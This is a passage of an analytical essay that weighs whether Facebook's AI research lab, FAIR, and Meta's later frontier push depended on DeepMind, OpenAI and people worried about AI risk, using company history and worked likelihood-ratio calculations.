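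### The safety board and the choice of Google

Worry about AI risk affected DeepMind's sale through the proposed safety board, which Zuckerberg refused, according to Olson, and Google accepted. Futurism, reporting on Hodson's article, says the safeguards and review boards set up at the sale could mean that AGI, if DeepMind ever built it, would stay under the control of Hassabis and his team instead of becoming another Google technology.

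That is a large concession for a buyer to make, at least on paper, but it may not have decided the sale. Musk, who talked about the danger more than any other bidder, also tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis turned him down because Musk did not have the computing power. If safety had come first, Musk's bid should have had a better chance, although Hassabis may have doubted that Musk was the right person to keep AI safe.

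Computing power does not clearly explain why DeepMind chose Google over Facebook, since Facebook also ran huge data centres. The board may have made the difference, along with Hassabis's judgement at dinner that Zuckerberg did not care enough about AI. But if Hassabis did not really like Zuckerberg and was using him to hurry Google, as Mallaby told the Council, Facebook was unlikely to buy DeepMind with or without a board.

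The board's later history does not help to show how much it mattered in 2013, because Hassabis could not have foreseen it when he sold DeepMind. He may have believed that the promise would hold. Google did set up a board, and both companies declined to say who sat on it. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of it at SpaceX and, according to Mallaby, used what they had heard there to help start a rival, OpenAI. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win more autonomy from Google and had failed by 2023.

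### What Facebook wanted from DeepMind

Facebook offered large signing bonuses and refused the board, which suggests it did not value the founders' fears about AI. Zuckerberg wanted the researchers and their skills, and LeCun could recruit similar people without sharing those fears.

However, DeepMind's talent was partly tied to what its people believed. According to The AI Corner, Hassabis paid himself nothing, and some of his researchers received offers of $10 million. People who stay in those circumstances usually believe in what they are doing. Their belief that AGI was possible, and that DeepMind would get there first, helped hold together the team that Facebook tried to buy. But that belief is AGI-motivation, and someone can believe AGI is possible without fearing it, as LeCun does.

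Worry about AI risk may still have affected FAIR indirectly. Facebook made the higher offer, so a DeepMind run by people with no views on AGI might well have gone there, and FAIR would then probably not have existed in the form it took. Whether the worry had this effect depends on why the founders refused. According to Mallaby, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg was as excited about 3D printing as about AI, which suggests that he was guided by his ambition to build AGI. Olson says the talks broke down over the board, which suggests fear of what DeepMind might build. If Olson is right, people worried about AI helped determine who ran Facebook's laboratory and how freely it published, but not whether Facebook had a leading laboratory, because it would have owned DeepMind if they had been less worried.

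## How rivals shaped Facebook's AI work after 2013

Even if Facebook founded FAIR independently in 2013, the lab could still owe its later importance to competitors. FAIR was small for its first few years, and Facebook spent less on AI than it would a decade later. If Facebook reached the frontier only because it was chasing DeepMind or OpenAI, the lab's independent origin would prove much less. So it matters whether Facebook's major steps followed a rival's, and whether it would probably have taken them anyway.

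### Researchers and their pay

In January 2014, just after Google bought DeepMind, Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students. He thought about a dozen worked at DeepMind, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). By his estimates, Google had acquired about a quarter of these experts. At the $400 million reported that week, it paid about $33 million for each, and more if the higher reports of the price were right. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research compared the experts' pay to that of first-year quarterbacks in American football.

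Pay for less famous researchers rose too. DeepMind paid its researchers about $100,000 a year in 2013. By 2016, its staff costs were $138 million for 400 employees, an average of $345,000 each, according to The New York Times' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*. The two figures are not quite comparable because staff costs include more than salaries. The newspaper put typical pay for AI specialists at $300,000 to $500,000 in salary and shares. OpenAI had to compete on pay even though it was a non-profit. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reported that OpenAI paid one researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016, and that salaries and benefits made up over $7 million of the $11 million it spent in its first year.

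DeepMind and OpenAI helped push up pay for AI researchers, and Facebook had to match it, but other companies were hiring too. Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 to work on self-driving cars, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook all opened laboratories in Toronto or Montreal to be near the researchers there. Element AI, a Montreal company, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could do serious AI research. With so many rich companies competing for them, pay would have risen steeply even without DeepMind. The competition made FAIR more expensive to run, but there is little sign that it changed what FAIR worked on.

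### Go

Computer Go is a better test because Facebook and DeepMind worked on it at the same time. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player usually has a hundred or more possible moves, so a program cannot look far ahead by checking every line of play. According to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu of FAIR began developing their program, Darkforest, in May 2015.

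In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) represented each board position as a 19-by-19 image with up to 25 channels, which recorded features such as where each side's stones were and how many empty points each group had next to it. A 12-layer convolutional network learned from tens of thousands of recorded games to predict where a human would play. Earlier networks had learned to predict only the next move, but Tian and Zhu trained theirs to predict the next three so that it would learn something about plans as well as immediate replies.

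The new network predicted the next move correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 55% for the best earlier one, but its gain in playing strength was much larger. The earlier network had won 11% of its games against Pachi, a free Go program, when Pachi was set to search heavily. The best version of Darkforest won about 73%. Tian and Zhu argued that some moves matter much more than others, so average accuracy is a poor guide to who wins.

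On KGS, an online Go server, this version held a rank of 3 dan without looking ahead. (Amateur ranks go up to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale.) It played well across the whole board but sometimes lost groups of stones through local mistakes. To correct this, Tian and Zhu added Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations and favours the moves that lead to the most wins. The combined program reached 5 dan. It came third in a KGS tournament for computers in January 2016, and its makers said it would have won without a bug in its time management.

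That same month Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that scientists had been trying to teach computers to win at Go for 20 years, and added, "We're getting close." The British Go Association reproduces his post in *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*. According to Inverse, he posted it just before midnight Pacific time on a Tuesday, about twelve hours before Google announced that DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Tian and Zhu acknowledged that AlphaGo was stronger than their program.

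Zuckerberg probably timed his post about Go deliberately. In Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook* (2016), an anonymous source said that people in Facebook's AI team had heard rumours of DeepMind's announcement, and that Zuckerberg therefore probably knew about it. The article also suggested that Facebook had rushed out an update, with typos, to its research paper. This account of the rumours comes from one source, but chief executives don't often post about amateur-level Go at midnight, and DeepMind's announcement is a good explanation for the post.

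Zuckerberg's wish to get in first shows that he cared about DeepMind in 2016, but it is weaker evidence that DeepMind was the reason for the project. Darkforest did extend earlier work by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, all of whom later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. Kavukcuoglu, whom Facebook had tried to hire in 2013, was also a co-author. Tian had also told Wired that the two companies had a "friendly rivalry". But Go had been a standard problem in AI for decades, and academics had trained networks to play it too. *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (American Go E-Journal, 2015), citing Wired, reports that Tian was attracted to the problem because it was so hard, and that he thought solving it would help to improve the AI behind the social network.

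The same thing happened on a smaller scale with StarCraft, a war strategy computer game. WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017) reported that Facebook had released data from 65,000 human games just as DeepMind was stepping up its StarCraft research. Such projects brought prestige, but they used few people and did not make Facebook a frontier lab. Without DeepMind, FAIR would have had one less competitor at board games but would otherwise have been much the same.

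### After ChatGPT

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, changed direction far more sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a network that can answer questions and write after being trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. According to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), Meta had no great plans for a consumer product such as a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. It used AI mainly in research and to recommend and moderate posts, while Zuckerberg concentrated on the metaverse, his project for virtual worlds.

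FAIR was already building language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT, however. About two weeks earlier, it had released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts. Galactica made up research papers and wrote fluently about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew it after three days of criticism. FAIR's researchers then spent the winter on a new family of models, LLaMA, which Meta released on 24 February 2023.

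LLaMA came out 12 weeks after ChatGPT, a short time to conceive, train and test a new family of large models. The New York Times (2023) reported that LeCun's scientists in Paris had a bot called Genesis that was "pretty much ready to go" when Meta's lawyers and policy staff objected to releasing it. Genesis was probably an early name for LLaMA. If so, FAIR had done much of the work before Meta's executives decided how to answer OpenAI. But FAIR was not working in isolation from OpenAI, whose GPT-3 dated from 2020. After talking to LeCun, Heikkilä wrote that by early 2022 all the major laboratories had some version of the technology and treated it as an experiment.

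ChatGPT made Meta willing to stake more on these experiments. Heikkilä describes a "frantic scramble" at the company, whose leaders decided to bet everything on Llama. On the Monday after LLaMA's release, Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple, would lead it, and that Zuckerberg wanted to "turbocharge" the work. A later New York Times report, carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, described the group as Meta's response to ChatGPT.

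LeCun played down ChatGPT in January 2023, and Fortune (2023) found that AI researchers generally agreed with him. They thought the big companies had much the same technology and OpenAI had packaged it better. This is a fair account of the science, but it also explains the scramble. Meta already had the researchers and the models, and OpenAI had shown Meta's managers that the public wanted such models.

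Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use, and by July 2024 its largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several tests. In 2024 the company expected capital spending of up to $40 billion. It was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, whereas Darkforest's best network had trained on four for about two weeks. Meta became a frontier lab in 2023 and 2024 by any definition based on the most capable models of the day.

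In January 2024, Zuckerberg also moved FAIR into the same part of the company as the generative AI group and told FAIR to develop AGI. Fortune described the move as an attempt to catch OpenAI and noted that AGI had never been the company's main concern. LeCun had wanted to build AGI from the start, but for ten years nobody above him had pressed him to do it quickly.

### Superintelligence Labs

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a failure. Critics accused Meta of gaming the tests it used to advertise the model, and LeCun later told Heikkilä that the "results were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

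In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* that on 30 June Zuckerberg reorganised all of the company's AI work around "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Wang took charge of the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became one of its four groups, and another, TBD Lab, got the job of building the main models.

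Zuckerberg was again trying to hire from his rivals, as he had in 2013, but the pay was now much higher. Meta offered some researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, while Google had reportedly bought all of DeepMind for $650 million, less than seven such bonuses. Andrew Bosworth, by now Meta's chief technology officer, called the market unprecedented in his 20 years as an executive and said that Altman was making counteroffers. Musk's AI company, xAI, hired more than a dozen people from Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, while Musk complained that Meta's offers were "insane". Roytburg (2025) reported in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* that by December 2025 Zuckerberg and OpenAI were both delivering soup by hand to people they wanted to hire.

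LeCun left Meta in November 2025. He told Heikkilä that large language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", and that the people hired for the new division were "completely LLM-pilled". He preferred world models, which learn from video how physical things behave and use that to plan. Zuckerberg liked this research, by LeCun's account, but Meta was now racing to build something else. LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to pursue world models.

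Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, on 8 April 2026. Two months later, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it the company's "most credible AI model yet". In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that anyone can download. Wang's researchers therefore returned Meta to the competition after LeCun left, using the approach he had argued against.

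### Why OpenAI existed

If Meta was chasing OpenAI, it matters whether worry about AI led to OpenAI's founding. The case that it did is stronger than the same case for DeepMind. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to control the most powerful AI. They said openly that such AI might be dangerous. Musk had already tried and failed to buy DeepMind.

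Musk had also quarrelled with Page at a party in 2015 about whether AI would destroy humanity. Musk later said that an insult from Page was "the last straw", according to a New York Times story reprinted by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). This account suits Musk, who now competes with Google and has fallen out with OpenAI, and rivalry and money were surely among his motives too. But his reason for founding OpenAI makes little sense unless he was worried about AI, whereas Thiel's investment in DeepMind makes sense as a financial bet.

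### What Facebook did without a rival's prompt

Many of FAIR's achievements have no obvious connection with DeepMind or OpenAI. Fortune credits it with breakthroughs in machine translation and computer vision, both of which Facebook needed for its own users and photographs. In 2017 FAIR released PyTorch, which grew out of the Torch software library. OpenAI later relied on PyTorch, adopting it as its standard in 2020 and using it for ChatGPT.

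FAIR was also open before it had to compete with either company's chatbots. LeCun told Goldman that his first question about the job had been whether Facebook would release its work. He and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, later pressed for the open release of Llama 2. Zuckerberg also had a competitive reason to agree. In July 2024 he wrote that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system that could restrict what it built, as he felt Apple and Google had done with mobile phones. Releasing Llama also gave other companies less reason to buy from OpenAI.

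Meta's leaders competed with rival labs but did not come to share those labs' worries about AI. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later became one of the biggest funders of AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions", but Zuckerberg continued to release them. Nothing suggests that people with these worries persuaded anybody at Meta in these years, so any influence they had on the company came through what they built.

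### 2013 or 2022

Rivals influenced by concerns about AI risk shaped Facebook's AI work more after 2022 than in 2013. In 2013 Facebook had good reasons to build a laboratory whether or not it could buy DeepMind. In 2023 Meta reorganised its AI work within three months of ChatGPT's release, and LeCun, who was there and disliked the result, attributes the reorganisation to ChatGPT. Meta's sudden interest in AGI also came after OpenAI's success, although LeCun had been available to pursue it for a decade.

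In both episodes, Facebook's researchers had started work without prompting from the rival, and the open question is how far the rival led Zuckerberg to spend more and aim higher. The answer is much clearer for OpenAI because we can compare Facebook's plans before and after.

Even so, OpenAI mostly affected when Meta changed direction. Google had similar models and plenty of money, and some company would probably have released a good chatbot to the public within a few years. Meta would then have made the same change later, to catch up with Google.

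## How much FAIR can still prove about other labs

Facebook would probably have built FAIR without DeepMind, but nobody can be sure. That uncertainty makes FAIR weaker evidence about other companies, but it can still count for something, and probability theory gives a way to work out how much.

### How evidence counts for a claim

The usual measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines it as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is useless.

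The ratio is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The encyclopedia's example is an American chosen at random from those alive at the start of 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million died that year, so the odds that this person died are about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, a ratio of about 10. Learning that the person was at least 75 is therefore strong evidence of death, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 11, or 8%, so the person probably survived.

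### FAIR with invented numbers

We can test the claim that frontier labs arise without AI-risk influence, using invented probabilities. Suppose that if the claim is true, there was a 0.8 chance that Facebook would create FAIR. If it is false, and such labs need AI-risk-influenced people somewhere behind them, suppose the chance was 0.2, since a rich company might occasionally build one anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance would move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

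The figure of 0.2 doesn't include the effect of rival laboratories. If worried people had founded another laboratory, it might have provoked Facebook into starting its own. Suppose that would have happened in half the cases where Facebook would otherwise have done nothing. The chance that FAIR would exist if the claim is false then rises from 0.2 to 0.6 (0.2 plus half of the remaining 0.8). The ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, and the same reader ends up 57% confident in the claim instead of 80%.

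The facts about FAIR are the same in both calculations. In the second, though, FAIR would be unsurprising even if labs did need worried people, so its existence is weak evidence about whether they do. A medical test that comes out positive for most healthy patients is uninformative for the same reason.

The ratio depends heavily on the rival's chance of provoking Facebook. It is 2.5 if that chance is 15%, 1.8 if it is 30%, and 1 if it is 75%, in which case FAIR would be no evidence. Changing the 0.8 makes less difference. Even if FAIR were certain to exist when the claim is true, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

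The reader's starting opinion matters too. Someone who gave the claim a 20% chance would reach 50% with a ratio of 4, but only 25% with a ratio of 1.3.

### Multiplying the links

The objection is that FAIR needed DeepMind and that DeepMind needed people influenced by concerns about AI risk. If the first claim has a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.5, the chance that both are true is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The 0.3 favors the objection, because an 80% chance that Facebook would have built a laboratory within a few years anyway leaves only 0.2. The second probability is 0.5 because Hassabis reached his first investor through the rationalist community's conference, but the investor's motives seem to have been mainly financial.

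| Chance that FAIR needed DeepMind | If DeepMind needed worried people: 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The product is never larger than the smaller of the two chances, and in this table it passes one half only when both are high. If the chance that FAIR needed DeepMind is 0.3 and the other chance is 0.5, raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the product, while raising the second by 0.1 adds only 0.03. A dated email from Zuckerberg to LeCun would therefore probably be more useful than a new interview with Thiel.

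The two probabilities can be multiplied only if the reader judges one link assuming the other is true, as the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* requires. Doing so probably helps the objection slightly. If FAIR needed DeepMind, companies in 2013 were less eager to fund ambitious AI research than they seemed, and Hassabis would have found it harder to replace Thiel. Raising 0.5 to 0.6 for this reason makes the product 0.18.

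The calculation also covers only one way worried people could have influenced Facebook. They could also have helped make AGI a more respectable subject, which might have made Zuckerberg more willing to fund LeCun's long-term aims. There is no evidence that this happened, but people who break an event into steps often overlook other ways it could have happened, so 0.15 may be a little low.

FAIR can be weak evidence about other labs even if the objection has only a 15% chance of being right. That 15% is an overall estimate, while the likelihood ratio depends on how probable the objection would be if labs did need worried people. On that supposition, both links in the objection look more probable. If each has a probability of 0.7, their product is 0.49, which is close to the one-half that brought the ratio down to 1.3.

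### When either of two causes would have been enough

Mallaby may well be right that Hassabis's refusal moved Zuckerberg to hire LeCun. It can still be unlikely that FAIR needed DeepMind, because an event can have several causes that would each have been sufficient alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired.

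In a similar case, called pre-emption, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The assassin who shoots kills the dictator, but the dictator would have died without her because the other assassin would have fired.

FAIR could be a case of either overdetermination or pre-emption. In the autumn of 2013 Zuckerberg knew that Google was ahead in deep learning, he had seen Ranzato's results, and at some point he heard Hassabis's refusal. If any one of these alone would have been enough for him to start the lab, FAIR is overdetermined. If the refusal made him act at once, and the other pressures would have made him act by the following spring, the refusal pre-empted them. The difference doesn't matter for an argument about other labs, because in both cases Facebook would have started a lab without DeepMind.

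Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the refusal moved Zuckerberg and, if it did, a 0.4 chance that nothing else would have done so within a few years. The chance that FAIR needed DeepMind is then 0.28, about the same as before. Conclusive proof that the refusal moved him would raise that chance only to 0.4, and the chance that the whole objection holds from about 0.15 to 0.2.

DeepMind may also have changed only the date of FAIR's founding. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a forest that would have caught fire in January but caught fire in February because it rained in December. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. By the same reasoning, DeepMind would not be the reason Facebook had a laboratory.

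One event can also cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. In an example by Douglas Ehring, a man throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. It seems wrong to say that the salts caused the ignition, since a yellow flame would have done the same. Similarly, people worried about AI may have influenced DeepMind without causing Facebook to start FAIR. They led DeepMind to demand a safety board, but Zuckerberg wanted its researchers. The comparison works only if DeepMind would have existed without the worried people, because the fire was already burning when the man added the salts.

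### Three claims of different strength

People can cite FAIR as evidence for three different claims: that a company will fund deep-learning research without help from people worried about AI, that it will build a frontier lab, and that it will do so as early as this actually happened.

FAIR supports the claim about funding research, but Microsoft and Baidu are already strong evidence for it. With a likelihood ratio of 4, learning of FAIR moves a reader from 95% sure to about 99% sure.

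The claim about frontier labs is harder to support, because FAIR began as a small research group and Meta caught up with the best language models only after ChatGPT. For FAIR to be a frontier lab that owed nothing to worried people, both its founding and Meta's later push would have to be independent of them. If we use invented chances of 0.85 for the founding and 0.5 for the push, the chance of both is about 0.43. A reader who thinks Meta would have made the same push a few years later to catch up with Google could reasonably use 0.8 for the push, which gives 0.68.

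FAIR is weakest as evidence about timing. DeepMind could much more easily have changed when Facebook founded FAIR than been the only reason for founding it. Even if DeepMind had no effect on the date, that date would be little evidence of when a company would have trained very large language models, which Facebook did much later. This weakens FAIR as an answer to habryka and Pace, whose complaint, as Marginal Revolution reprinted it, was partly about timing. They could accept that Facebook would have founded FAIR without anyone worried about AI and still believe that those worried people brought AGI forward by years.

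The essay *the counterfactual quiet agi timeline* shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. It describes an imagined history without Yudkowsky's influence, DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The ImageNet result of 2012 still happens, and Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories continue the work, but Facebook plays no part in the story. Large language models appear quietly inside cloud-computing companies, and the first with a trillion adjustable weights comes years later than in reality. By 2027 companies are spending heavily on better hardware and have nearly caught up with the pace that some forecasters expect in the real world.

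The essay admits that "none of this is evidence", and its dates are guesses. But its story is coherent, and it suggests that no single number can measure how much worried people sped up AI, because a gap of several years in 2020 could shrink to almost nothing by 2027. Even in a history without those people, a company like Facebook could easily have founded a research laboratory in 2013 or 2014. FAIR's existence is therefore weak evidence about whether powerful AI would have arrived on the same schedule without them.

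### Two replies

Defenders of FAIR as evidence might say it proves little that Facebook reacted to a rival, because every lab does. OpenAI's founders, for example, were partly reacting to Google. That is true as far as it goes, but the objection to using FAIR holds only if Facebook was reacting to a rival that would not have existed without worried people and that no other rival could have replaced. If Facebook was reacting to Google's photo search, FAIR is as good a case as if it had been reacting to nobody.

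However, anyone who defends FAIR as evidence by pointing out that labs copy one another can no longer count Google, Baidu and Facebook as three separate pieces of evidence. Likelihood ratios for separate observations can be multiplied together only if the observations are independent, given the claim. Three unconnected labs with a ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 64, enough to take a sceptic from 20% to 94%. If two of the labs simply copied the third, the combined ratio would be about 4, and the same sceptic would reach only 50%.

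Another reply is that FAIR still shows that a lab can thrive under leaders who reject AI doom. The objection doesn't weaken this point, because the reasons a lab exists don't determine what its leaders believe. Even if Facebook had founded FAIR only because it lost DeepMind, LeCun would still have thought the talk of catastrophe absurd, and his researchers would still have built PyTorch.

But the critics can accept that other people can run a lab well, because their complaint is about who helped start the labs. FAIR also can't show whether a lab can thrive without AGI-motivated people, since LeCun was one. It is good evidence only that leaders don't need to fear AI doom to run a lab well. The failure of Llama 4 in 2025 doesn't change this, because Meta's leaders were no more worried about AI doom a year earlier, when Llama 3 succeeded.
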